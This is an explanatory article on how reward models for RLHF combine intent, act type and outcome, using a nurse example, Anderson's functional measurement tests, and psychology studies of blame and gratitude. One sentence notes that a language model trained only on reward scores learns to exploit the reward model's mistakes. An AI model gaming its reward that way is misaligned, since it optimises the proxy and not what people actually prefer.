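# Testing how reward models combine intent, act and outcome

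## What does it mean for a reward model to combine intent, act and outcome?

A reward model is a neural network, trained on human preferences, that gives a text a single score. The higher the score, the more strongly the network predicts that people would prefer the text. Developers train language models on these scores using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so whatever raises the score tends to become more common in the language model's writing.

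Some of the text that a reward model scores describes someone's conduct. People judging that conduct can consider the agent's intent (what the agent was trying to bring about), the act type (what kind of thing the agent did, such as keeping or breaking a rule) and the outcome (what happened as a result), but the reward model gives the whole text a single score. The combination rule is the function that turns these separate features into one judgment. An ordinary reward model learns this rule in training, without anyone specifying it, so anyone who wants to know the rule has to test for it.

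Psychologists study how people combine intent, act and outcome by writing versions of a case that cover every combination of these features (a factorial design), collecting a judgment of each version, and inferring the rule from the pattern of judgments. The method should carry over to reward models, which can score as many versions as researchers write.

### How developers build a reward model

Reward models are trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, gives an early and detailed account. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons, so the data contain a good deal of disagreement. *Reward Models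 Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that labels for reward models usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

The network starts out as a language model, which normally ends in a layer that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the usual conversion, described by Lambert (2025) in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small linear layer instead takes the model's final internal state, a long list of numbers, and produces one number as a weighted sum. The standard recipe keeps only the output at the last token, by which point the network has processed the prompt and the whole response. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) added such a layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, and trained the model with one pass through the human comparisons. The final layer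 being linear does not determine how the model combines intent with outcome, because the network beneath it is nonlinear and may have already combined them in some complicated way.

Training follows the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It sets the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal to the difference of their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

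P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person actually chose:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.82. If the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.20. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the scores together more than four times as strongly as it would have pushed them apart if the labeler had chosen A. When the scores are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, as *OR Else* (2026) points out.

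The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the same choice equally well, so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that responses written by its labelers averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

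### What the scores do in training

Once trained, the reward model stands in for the labelers. A language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a language model trained only to raise its score learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Lambert also describes a simpler use, best-of-N sampling, in which the system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

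*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) gives the formula for the model that this kind of training approximates. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score), where β sets the weight of the score relative to the penalty for drift. If β is 1 and one response scores 1.5 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 4.5. The result therefore depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, and the combination rule determines both.

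Practice in 2026 is mixed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the single-number reward model with a generative one, a language model that reasons about a response against a written rubric before scoring it. This is close to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare texts in words or numbers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also uses a generative reward model, and takes the mean of the scores on separate rubrics instead of asking for one overall score. The designers openly chose this rule for combining the rubric scores, but how the model arrives at each score is still an open question.

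### A nurse, a drug and 27 cases

In this example, a nurse gives a patient a drug. The case can vary in three ways, each with three levels. The numbers in the table are invented to help compare the rules.

| Feature | Best level | Middle level | Worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | to help (+3) | to save time (0) | to harm (−3) |
| Act type | follows the protocol (+1) | skips a check (−1) | falsifies the record (−2) |
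| Outcome | patient recovers (+2) | no change (0) | patient is injured (−2) |

Each combination of levels is a cell, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells. One cell might read: "A nurse wanted to finish the round early. The nurse gave a patient a drug without checking the dose. The patient recovered." Changing the first sentence changes only the intent. In some of the less obvious cells, a nurse who means to help might falsify a record to get a patient a drug that the rules would deny, or a nurse who means harm might follow the protocol exactly while hoping for a bad reaction. These unusual cells are the informative ones because they pair a good intent with a bad act, or a bad intent with a good act.

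Ordinary training data contain few comparisons like this. Nearly half of the prompts behind the InstructGPT reward model asked for a piece of writing, and most of the rest were questions, brainstorming, chat and rewriting. Labelers would rarely, if ever, have compared two nurses who differed only in intent. Any rule a reward model applies to the nurse is therefore largely a by-product of other comparisons and of what the underlying language model had already learned.

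### Four rules

Two of the 27 cases separate the rules well. In both, the nurse follows the protocol. In the first, the nurse means to help, but the patient is injured. In the second, the nurse means harm, but nothing happens to the patient.

Under an adding rule, each feature contributes a fixed amount whatever the others are. The well-meaning nurse who injures the patient scores 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, and the malicious nurse who does no harm scores −3 + 1 + 0 = −2. An injury lowers the score by two points whatever the nurse's intent. Which case scores lower depends on the amounts assigned to each feature. If intent were worth only half a point either way, the malicious nurse would score higher, at 0.5 against −0.5.

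Researchers often assume an additive rule when they analyze reward models. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) fitted an additive equation to the scores of an open reward model and found that harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text when other features were equal. Because the equation gives a single figure for harmlessness, it can't show whether harmlessness counts for more in some kinds of text than in others.

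An averaging rule makes the judgment a weighted mean. With equal weights, the two cases score 0.67 and −0.67, the same order as before. Averaging is hard to tell from adding when the weights stay fixed and every description mentions all three features, but the difference shows when a description leaves one out. If people are told only that the nurse meant to help and the patient recovered, the mean is 2.5. Also telling them that the nurse followed the protocol, which is mildly good, lowers the mean to 2 but raises the sum from 5 to 6. For the malicious nurse, the news that the patient's condition did not change has a value of zero, so it leaves the sum unchanged but softens the averaged judgment from −1 to −0.67.

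With a multiplying rule, one feature scales the effect of another. In the simplest version, blame is ill will times damage. The well-meaning nurse has no ill will and the malicious nurse did no damage, so neither is blamed. Criminal law differs because it punishes attempts. A milder version penalizes malice on its own and also scales the penalty for an injury by intent, so a nurse who meant well might lose one point for an injury that would lose a malicious nurse four.

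Under a looser, configural rule, the weight or even the meaning of a feature depends on the pattern of the others. An injury might count for little if the nurse followed the protocol but heavily if the nurse skipped a check, so well-meant acts that end badly would not all get the same verdict. Following the protocol normally counts in the nurse's favor, but it might look like cover once the reader knows that the nurse wanted the patient hurt. A veto is the simplest example of a configural rule. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) contrasts the usual assumption in decision theory, that people trade considerations off against one another, with theories in which some moral constraints cannot be traded off. If intent to harm is a veto, the harmless malice scores at the bottom of the scale, and a patient's recovery would not raise its score.

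Each rule tends to leave its own pattern in a complete table of scores, and formal tests can pick many of these patterns out.

### Why the rule matters

A hypothetical reward model, Model A, adds the values given above. A second, Model B, does the same, except that it gives a score of −7 to any text that describes intent to harm.

| Case | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Means to help, follows protocol, patient recovers | 6 | 6 |
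| Wants to save time, skips check, no change | −1 | −1 |
| Means harm, falsifies record, patient is injured | −7 | −7 |
| Wants to save time, skips check, patient is injured | −3 | −3 |
| Means harm, follows protocol, no change | −2 | −7 |

The two models give identical scores to the first three cases, where the features are all good, all middling or all bad, so a benchmark built from such cases would rate the models the same. They differ on the last two cases. Model A scores the malicious nurse above the careless one and predicts that 73% of people would choose the text about the malicious nurse, while Model B predicts about 2%. The models agree on one of the nine cells in which the nurse means harm.

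When labelers disagree, a reward model can also learn a rule that none of them holds. Suppose half of them judge as Model A does and half as Model B does. Then about 37% of their choices between the last two cases would favor the malicious nurse, and a reward model that fitted those choices perfectly would score that case half a point below the other, which matches neither group's view.

The numbers here are made up, but there is evidence that agreement in training leaves room for such differences. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models, then trained their own using the same preference data and procedure but different underlying language models. Reward models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher, while those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom higher. This shows that the same comparisons can produce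 different rankings, but because the finding is about single words, it does not show how either kind of model would score the nurse. High benchmark scores are not much reassurance either. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly often correlates poorly with the quality of the language model trained on its scores.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a reward model by varying intent, act type and outcome independently. The nearest work on reward models is *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which includes a test on Moral Stories, a collection of short stories that each have one ending where the character follows a social norm and one where the character breaks it. The character's intention is the same in both endings, but the act and its consequence change together, so a higher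 score for the good ending could come from either. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) is closer in method because it tests how judgments of several acts combine into a judgment of the person who did them, which psychologists studied in human participants in 1974. However, it tests language models that choose the morally better of two people, and it combines acts with other acts rather than with intent and outcome.

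## How can a combination rule be read from a table of judgments?

In the 1960s Norman Anderson, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, developed functional measurement, a method for inferring a combination rule from a table of judgments. It is part of his information integration theory, which describes how people combine several pieces of information into one judgment, such as the weight of a cylinder or the character of a stranger. The method requires a factorial design, such as the 27 nurse cases, and a number for every cell.

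### From description to judgment

Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, divides a judgment into three steps:

s = V(S) (valuation)
r = I(s₁, s₂, …) (integration)
R = M(r) (response)

S is a stimulus, such as the sentence "The nurse wanted to finish the round early." Valuation turns it into a subjective value s, which is how good or bad the reader takes that motive to be. Integration uses the combination rule I to combine the values into one inner response r. The response function M turns r into the number R that the reader writes down. With a reward model, S is still the sentence and R is the score.

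Researchers can observe only S and R, so testing a combination rule seems circular. To check whether people add intent to outcome, it would help to know what value they put on each, but there is no direct way to measure those values. Anderson illustrates the difficulty in *Context Effects as Foundation for Unified Theory* with the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. Felt heaviness may be the sum of a sensation of weight and a sensation of size, but none of the three can be measured independently. Asking people to rate each feature separately doesn't solve the problem, because if the ratings failed to add up, either the rule or the ratings could be wrong.

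Anderson's answer was to estimate the values by fitting the rule to the table. A table with three intents and three outcomes has nine cells. An adding rule has five adjustable numbers: an overall level, two differences among the intents and two among the outcomes. That leaves four cells to check the rule. If the rule is wrong, usually no set of values will fit all nine cells. Any values that do fit are the measurements. Tversky (1967) addressed a harder problem, in which researchers know only the order of the judgments and have to find the rule and the values together.

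### Adding gives parallel lines

The method is to plot the judgments with outcomes along the horizontal axis and a separate line for each intent. Anderson's parallelism theorem assumes that the inner response, r, is the sum of the feature values and that the observed response, R, is a linear function of r, so equal steps in r give equal steps in R. If both assumptions hold, the lines are parallel, and the row and column means of the table measure the feature values.

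The proof is short. Write a_j for the value of intent j and b_k for the value of outcome k. The premises together give

R(j,k) = c₀ + c₁(a_j + b_k)

where c₀ and c₁ set the zero point and the unit of the response scale. Subtract one intent's line from another's:

R(1,k) − R(2,k) = c₁(a₁ − a₂)

The outcome has dropped out, so the vertical distance between the two lines is the same at every outcome. Next, average row j over all the outcomes, writing b̄ for their mean value:

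mean of row j = c₁a_j + (c₀ + c₁b̄)

The part in brackets is the same for every row, so the row means differ from the intent values only in zero point and unit. The same is true of the column means and the outcome values.

The nurse's scores under the adding rule, with the act held at "follows the protocol", show this at work.

| Intent | Patient recovers | No change | Patient is injured | Row mean |
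|---|---|---|---|---|
| To help | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| To save time | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| To harm | 0 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Column mean | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Someone who saw only these nine scores could work out that each step in intent is worth three points and each step in outcome two, as in the values used to build the table. They could not recover the zero points, since the row means are 4, 1 and −2, while the original values were 3, 0 and −3. The larger steps in intent also don't show that intent matters more than outcome in general, because the size of the steps depends on which levels the researcher chose. If the worst outcome had been the patient's death, the outcome column means would probably have been further apart.

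In the 1977 paper, Anderson lists a third premise, that the features have independent effects, so the value of "the patient was injured" does not change with the sentence about intent. Parallel lines support all the premises at once, because the failure of any one of them would normally bend or spread the lines. However, two failures can cancel each other. If people multiply intent by outcome and then report the logarithm of the result, the lines are still parallel, because log(ab) = log a + log b. Anderson later wrote that this possibility "no longer seems serious", but he based this on a long record of human ratings, and a reward model's scores would need separate evidence.

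### Multiplying gives a fan

In the simplest multiplying rule from the nurse example, blame is ill will times damage. Here, each has three levels, worth 1, 2 and 3.

| Ill will | Damage 1 | Damage 2 | Damage 3 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Column mean | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The gap between neighboring lines now grows from 1 to 2 to 3, so the lines spread apart from left to right. Each line is straight, and all three would meet at zero damage if extended to the left. A nurse with no ill will would have a flat line at zero, because zero times any damage is zero.

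The linear fan theorem is the counterpart of the parallelism theorem. Its premises are that r is a product and that the response is linear, which gives

R(j,k) = c₀ + c₁a_jb_k

The mean of column k is c₀ + c₁āb_k, where ā is the mean of the row values. Column means are therefore a linear function of the column values, as they were under adding. When a researcher spaces the outcomes along the horizontal axis by their column means, each row becomes a straight line whose slope is proportional to a_j. In the table above, the slopes are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the researcher instead plotted a scratch, a broken arm and a death at equal intervals, a true multiplying rule could give kinked lines, because the step from a broken arm to a death is probably larger than the step from a scratch to a broken arm.

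Checking whether lines are parallel does not require this care, because changing the horizontal spacing bends every line in the same way and does not change the vertical distances between them.

### Two levels cannot identify multiplication

Suppose a study of blame used only levels 1 and 3 of each feature. Its four cells would be 1, 3, 3 and 9, and the gap between the two lines would grow from 2 to 6. That pattern fits multiplication, but it also fits a rule under which people add the two features and then add four extra points when the worst intent is combined with the worst damage. Restoring the middle level distinguishes the two rules. Each cell below gives the multiplying rule's value first and the adding rule's value second.

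| Ill will | Damage 1 | Damage 2 | Damage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| 2 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 6 / 4 |
| 3 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 4 | 9 / 9 |

The rules produce the same values in the corner cells of the table but different values in the interior cells. Under the surcharge rule, the lower two lines are parallel and the top line turns sharply upward at the end.

The same thing happens with any two-by-two table. An adding rule uses up three of the four numbers and leaves one, the interaction contrast:

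D = R(1,1) − R(1,2) − R(2,1) + R(2,2)

If D is zero, the lines are parallel. If D is anything else, some multiplying rule fits the table perfectly, provided the researcher may choose the zero point. For example, the scores 2 and 3 in one row and 4 and 9 in the other do not fit a multiplying rule as they stand. Subtracting 1.5 from each gives 0.5 and 1.5 in the first row and 2.5 and 7.5 in the second, so the second number in each row is three times the first. Such a zero point always exists because two points always make a straight line, and two straight lines that are not parallel always meet.

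If reward scores had a known zero point, a two-by-two table could test plain multiplication, because the ratio between the two scores would have to be the same in both rows. Their zero is arbitrary, so a two-by-two experiment can show that a reward model does not simply add, but not what it does instead. With three levels of each feature, there are nine cells and the multiplying rule takes six numbers, which leaves three cells to test the rule.

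### Why a good fit is not enough

The predictions of an additive equation can correlate highly with scores that were not produced by adding, so checking that correlation is no substitute for the plot. An additive equation fitted to the multiplication table above predicts 0, 2, 4 in the first row, 2, 4, 6 in the second and 4, 6, 8 in the third. These predictions have a correlation of 0.96 with the true values, which were all produced by multiplying.

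Anderson found the same thing in real data. He fitted an additive model to each of five experiments in which the lines' departure from parallelism was statistically reliable, and got correlations between 0.964 and 0.9997.

| Task | Correlation with the additive model | Departure from parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the average loudness of four bursts of noise | 0.964 | The spread between lines shrinks from 1.30 to 0.86 scale steps |
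| Judge the average grayness of two chips by magnitude estimation | 0.983 | The spread varies by more than two to one |
| Rate the heaviness of cylinders of different sizes | 0.996 | One cell is out of line |
| Choose a gray halfway between two others | 0.997 | The spread grows by 27% |
| Choose a rod halfway in length between two others | 0.9997 | The lines converge slightly, even after a transformation that favors adding |

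He had estimated the feature values from the same data by least squares, which gives an additive model its best fit, so wrong values could not explain the failures. He argued that the correlations were high because any roughly plausible model predicts low responses to low stimuli and high responses to high ones, which alone produces most of the correlation. The departures that distinguish one rule from another make up a small part of the total variation.

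Revel and colleagues fitted an additive equation to reward scores, but even a close fit would not show that the reward model combines the features by adding them. The better procedure is to look at whether the lines are parallel and then apply an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a table into a part due to each feature separately and a part due to their interaction. The interaction part tests parallelism directly. This test is sensitive enough that one stray cell produced a significant result in Anderson's cylinder experiment.

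A significant interaction can come from the response scale or from a failure of the proposed rule. In the experiment on grays, Anderson attributed it to the response scale, the standard Munsell numbering of grays, and concluded that people's rule for finding the midpoint was sound. In the experiment with rods, he rejected the rule for length because no order-preserving rescaling of the responses could make the raw data additive.

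### Leaving a feature out separates averaging from adding

With fixed weights, averaging gives parallel lines too, so the researcher has to add descriptions that omit a feature.

We can score the outcomes as 0 for an injury, 4 for no change and 8 for a recovery, and give the intent to save time a middling value of 4.

| Description | Injured (0) | No change (4) | Recovers (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 0 | 4 | 8 |
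| Outcome and medium intent, averaged | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Outcome and medium intent, added | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Under averaging, the line for outcome alone is steeper than the line for outcome with intent, and the two cross at "no change", because mentioning the middling intent raises the judgment of a nurse whose patient was injured and lowers the judgment of a nurse whose patient recovered. Under adding, mentioning that intent shifts every judgment by the same amount in the same direction, so the lines stay parallel.

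The crossing is useful in practice because it depends only on which of two judgments is higher. Stretching or squeezing the response scale without changing the order of the judgments can turn parallel lines into a fan, but it can't make a crossing appear or disappear. Anderson gives the crossing as an example of a test that can eliminate a rule using only the order of the judgments.

The slopes of the lines also show how much weight the outcome has. Changing the outcome moves the judgment by eight points when only the outcome is given and by four when the intent is given too, so under the averaging rule the outcome has half of the total weight. A complete table can't provide that figure, because a large weight on a small difference in value has the same effect on the judgment as a small weight on a large difference.

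The test assumes that readers treat an omitted feature as absent, but they may guess it instead. A reader who learns only that the patient was injured may suspect a bad intent, and one who learns only of a recovery may assume a good one. If such a reader guesses an intent exactly as good or bad as the outcome and then adds the two, the outcome-alone line runs 0, 8, 16, while the line for a stated medium intent runs 4, 8, 12. The lines cross, so an adding rule looks like an averaging rule. If a reader who averages guesses the same intent every time, the outcome-alone line becomes parallel to the others and the crossing disappears. Researchers can ask human participants what they assumed about the missing feature. For a reward model they would need another check, such as comparing cases that omit the intent with cases stating that nobody knows what the nurse intended.

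Applying the test to all three of the nurse's features requires 63 descriptions: every single feature (9), every pair (27) and the original complete cases (27).

### The initial impression

People have some opinion of a nurse before they learn anything about the case. Anderson's averaging model includes this as an initial impression, with a value s₀ and a weight w₀ of its own:

r = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …)

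Averaging can explain why a second, equally good piece of information normally improves a judgment, provided the average includes an initial impression. Suppose a reader learns that a nurse's patient recovered (8), and then that the nurse meant to help (also 8). If the initial impression has a value of 4 and the same weight as each feature, the recovery alone gives (4 + 8)/2 = 6. Adding the good intent gives (4 + 8 + 8)/3 = 6.67, because the initial impression is now a smaller share of the average. Without the initial impression, the average would stay at 8, and the improvement would seem to show that the reader was adding the values.

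To separate the rules, a researcher therefore has to add a feature that is milder than what the reader already knows, because adding a second excellent feature raises the judgment under both rules. The crossing remains when the initial impression is included. With the same weights, outcome alone gives 2, 4 and 6, and outcome with the medium intent gives 2.67, 4 and 5.33.

The initial impression also makes a feature's effect depend on how much information is given, because each extra feature reduces the effect of the others. Parallel lines stay parallel when every cell in the table has the same number of features, but not when the table mixes complete and incomplete descriptions. A researcher who treated the incomplete descriptions as ordinary levels of a feature could then mistake plain averaging for a more complex rule.

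### Unequal weights

Averaging also produces non-parallel lines within a complete table when some levels of a feature carry more weight than others, for instance when the reader pays more attention to an injury than to a recovery. The lines stay parallel if all intents share one weight and all outcomes share another, even if intent weighs twice as much as outcome. To illustrate unequal weights within a feature, we can keep the values 0, 4 and 8 for both features, leave out the initial impression, and give an injury a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1.

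| Intent | Injured (value 0, weight 3) | No change (value 4, weight 1) | Recovers (value 8, weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To harm (0) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| To save time (4) | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| To help (8) | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The difference between meaning to help and meaning to harm is worth two points when the patient is injured and four points when the patient recovers or doesn't change. The injury takes up so much of the total weight that little is left for intent. If outcome multiplied intent, the table would show a fan, with the gap widening again from "no change" to recovery, but it stays at four points. Anyone who tested only injuries and recoveries would see the gap double and could easily mistake this pattern for multiplication.

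This ambiguity delayed Anderson's own program. By his account, averaging was by far the most common simple rule in human judgment, but the weights were often unequal, so many early experiments gave non-parallel lines. At first he could not tell whether the weights or the rating scale was responsible. He solved this partly by deliberately varying the weights and checking whether the lines moved as the averaging rule predicted.

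The nurse example allows a similar manipulation. One version could report the nurse's intent as ward gossip and another as the finding of an inquiry. If this raises the weight of intent from 1 to 3 while the weight of outcome stays at 1, the averaging rule shrinks the difference between injury and recovery from four points to two. Under an adding rule, better evidence about intent increases the effect of intent and leaves the effect of outcome unchanged.

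### Configural rules

Some rules are not algebraic in this way. Anderson describes experiments in which people tasted mixtures of sweet and sour. When they judged sweetness, their answers followed an exact subtraction rule. When they judged the total intensity of the same mixtures, their answers depended only on the stronger component. This dominant-component rule is configural, because whether the sourness counts depends on how sweet the mixture is. The rule can also depend on the question as much as on the material, so researchers using the same 27 cases may find one rule when they ask how much blame a nurse deserves and another when they ask whether the nurse is a good person.

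In a moral version, the nurse's score would depend entirely on the worst feature, so it would be the lower of the intent and outcome values. If both take values of 0, 4 and 8, the malicious nurse scores 0 throughout, and the helpful nurse scores 0, 4 and 8 as the outcome improves. Those two lines alone form a perfect fan, the pattern that multiplication produces. The nurse who wanted to save time scores 0, 4 and 4, and only the bend in this middle line rules out multiplication.

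Lines that are not parallel can come from multiplication, unequal weights, a veto, a worst-feature rule, or a sentence whose meaning changes with its neighbors. Anderson believed that the last of these is relatively rare in human judgment. He thought people settle the value of each piece of information before they combine it, and he cited the success of simple algebraic rules as evidence. That argument is reasonable where such a rule has fitted, but it helps little with a table that fits none of them. If "followed the protocol" is worth +1 for a kind nurse and −1 for a malicious one, the table looks the same whether the act's value changed before it was combined with the other information or the rule treated the act differently while combining them.

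Anderson conceded that perhaps most situations fall outside the parallelism theorem and related theorems, but he still thought the plots were worth making. If the response scale is linear, the pattern in the judgments accurately reflects the pattern in the underlying process, even when no short formula describes it.

### Three features

When intent, act type and outcome all vary, there are more rules to consider. A stands for intent, B for act type and C for outcome, and higher numbers mean more blame.

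Under A + B + C, each feature adds its own amount. Under A(B + C), the nurse's intent scales the blame for both the act and the outcome, so a well-meaning nurse receives less blame for both a falsified record and an injury. Under AB + C, intent scales only the blame for the act, and an injury adds the same amount of blame regardless of who caused it or why. Under ABC, each feature scales the effect of the other two, and there is no blame if any of them is zero.

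WordDisk's *Krantz's (1968) schema*, an encyclopedia entry on work by the mathematical psychologist David Krantz, calls A(B + C) distributive, AB + C dual-distributive and ABC multiplicative. The distributive and dual-distributive rules each have three versions, depending on which feature stands apart. For example, if intent is multiplied by outcome and act is then added, breaking the rules would carry a fixed penalty, while the penalty for an injury would depend on malice. Adding all three features and multiplying all three bring the total to eight rules. Krantz called such rules simple polynomials. A rule is a simple polynomial if it splits into a sum or product of two smaller parts that share no feature, and those parts split the same way until only single features remain. AB + BC + AC fails because every such split leaves some feature in both parts.

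To compare the rules, we again give each feature a level of 1, 2 or 3, from least to most blameworthy. The next table shows how much blame an injury adds, compared with a recovery, for four kinds of nurse.

| Rule | Means to help, follows protocol | Means to help, falsifies record | Means harm, follows protocol | Means harm, falsifies record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A(B + C) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
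| AB + C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ABC | 2 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| AB + BC + AC | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

An injury adds the same penalty in every case under both A + B + C and AB + C, so this comparison can't distinguish the two rules, but the penalty for falsifying the record can. If the patient recovers, falsifying the record instead of following the protocol adds two points under A + B + C, whatever the nurse's intent. Under AB + C, it adds two points if the nurse means to help and six if the nurse means harm.

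In a plot of the judgments, A + B + C gives parallel lines for every pair of features. A(B + C) gives a fan for intent and act and for intent and outcome, while act and outcome give parallel lines that are further apart when the intent is worse. AB + C gives a fan only for intent and act. ABC gives a fan for every pair, and each fan is wider when the third feature is worse.

AB + BC + AC and ABC both give non-parallel lines for every pair of features, so telling them apart requires checking for a three-way interaction, which is a change in the interaction between two features across the levels of a third. In the bottom row of the table (AB + BC + AC), falsifying the record raises the penalty for an injury by four points, whether the nurse means to help or harm. In the row above (ABC), it raises the penalty by four points if the nurse means to help and by twelve if the nurse means harm. ABC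 is the only one of the table's five rules with a three-way interaction.

Drawing a separate plot for each level of the third feature is safer than averaging over it. For example, in some reward model, skipping a check might make an injury count more when the nurse meant well, because it looks like negligence. It might make the injury count less when the nurse meant harm, because the malice already accounts for the injury. Averaging over intent could cancel these two effects. The plot of act against outcome would then show parallel lines, even though the lines are not parallel for either intent.

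The order of the judgments alone can identify some of these rules. Suppose one nurse skips a check and injures the patient, while another falsifies the record and the patient recovers. Under AB + C, if both nurses mean to help, the injury case gets more blame, by 5 to 4. If both mean harm, the falsified record gets more, by 10 to 9. Under A + B + C, A(B + C) and ABC, changing the shared intent could never reverse the order as long as all the values are positive. But when the values are positive, order can't separate A + B + C from ABC, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking. Telling those two apart requires assuming that the response scale is linear.

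Different tests can also disagree about the same data. Corstjens and Gautschi (1983), in *Conjoint Analysis*, compared two ways of deciding whether a person's preferences over three factors followed an additive rule, x + y + z, or a distributive rule, x(y + z). One method checked the order of the preferences against conditions that each rule implies, and the other fitted both formulas and compared their fit. The two methods gave a number of conflicting diagnoses, so a claim that a reward model follows the distributive rule would be more convincing if both supported it.

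## How do people combine intent and outcome?

From the mid-1970s, Anderson and his colleagues applied parallelism plots and crossover tests to moral judgment and usually found that people average intent and outcome. Other psychologists have since found cases in which a bad outcome counts for far more when the agent is also at fault. Averaging with fixed weights cannot produce that pattern. The two groups often asked different questions about different kinds of harm, so both sets of results may be sound.

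### Gratitude

Lane and Anderson (1976) asked 20 students to judge how much gratitude a helpful act deserved. The study paired each of three intentions with each of three values of the benefit, and also included descriptions that mentioned only the intention or only the value.

They had expected a multiplying rule because gratitude seems to need both a good intention and a benefit. A benefit that nobody meant to give hardly calls for thanks, however large it is, and multiplying by an intention of zero gives that result. Under this rule the lines on the plot would have fanned out, but they were nearly parallel. The F ratio for the interaction, which compares the departure from parallelism with the noise in the ratings, was 1.37 with 4 and 76 degrees of freedom. Chance alone tends to give a value near 1, and significance at the 5% level would have required about 2.5. A better intention therefore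 added about as much gratitude for a small benefit as for a large one.

Responses to the incomplete descriptions then ruled out the possibility that people add the facts together. The plotted line for judgments based on one fact crossed a line for judgments based on two, so the same extra fact raised gratitude in some cases and lowered it in others, as averaging predicts.

### Blame and the accident-configural rule

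Leon ran similar tests on blame, using three intents and four degrees of harm, with participants ranging from young children to adults. He also analyzed each participant separately and found that averaging was the most common rule. About a fifth of the children considered the amount of harm only when it was not accidental, and a few participants used only one feature throughout.

In *Moral Algebra of Harm and Recompense*, Hommers and Anderson call the children's pattern the accident-configural rule. A child using this rule might give a careless nurse 3, 5 and 7 points of blame as the harm grows, a malicious nurse 5, 7 and 9, and a nurse who had an accident 2 points whatever the harm. If blame is plotted against harm, the lines for the careless and malicious nurses rise in parallel and the line for the accident is flat. If a researcher left out the careless nurse, the remaining two lines would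 look just like multiplication of intent and harm.

The rule was fairly common among Leon's youngest participants and rare among adults. He suggested that older people may hold someone partly responsible even for an accident, because more care or foresight could have prevented it. In a later study, he found that mothers and sons resembled each other in whether they used the rule.

Surber (1977) also found lines that were not parallel, in an experiment that included both harmful and favorable outcomes. Hommers and Anderson reexamined her plot and found that the lines were parallel within each group of outcomes, and departed from parallel only when harmful outcomes were compared with favorable ones. Averaging can produce this pattern if harm has more weight than benefit, as in the earlier table, where an injury had a weight of 3 and so reduced the influence of intent.

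In an earlier study of recompense, Hommers and Anderson listed eight studies by five sets of authors that suggested people add or average intent and damage. The result also holds outside the usual samples of students and schoolchildren. *Relationships between punishment, damage, and intent to harm in the incarcerated* compared people who had served prison terms with people who had no criminal record, and found no fundamental difference in how the two groups combined intent and damage when judging punishment.

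### Ruined stamps

Hommers and Anderson then added recompense, meaning what an offender does to make up for the harm. They asked students in San Diego to imagine that another stamp collector had ruined some of their stamps. He either spilled a drink despite being very careful, left an open inkpot on the table after a warning, or poured ink on the stamps in anger. He ruined either 2 stamps or a larger number (10 or 16, depending on the experiment), and replaced none, half or all of them. The students marked the punishment he deserved on a 20-point scale. To encourage them to use the scale in equal steps, the researchers first gave them practice trials and showed them a very mild case and a very bad one to define its ends.

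The lines for fault and damage were parallel, with an interaction F ratio of 0.04 when the story did not mention recompense and 0.17 when it did. But when the offender replaced all the stamps, the students distinguished less between accident and malice, and between 2 ruined stamps and 10. The lines formed a fan, which suggested that recompense might reduce punishment by a constant proportion. Averaging could also explain the fan if full recompense had more weight than none.

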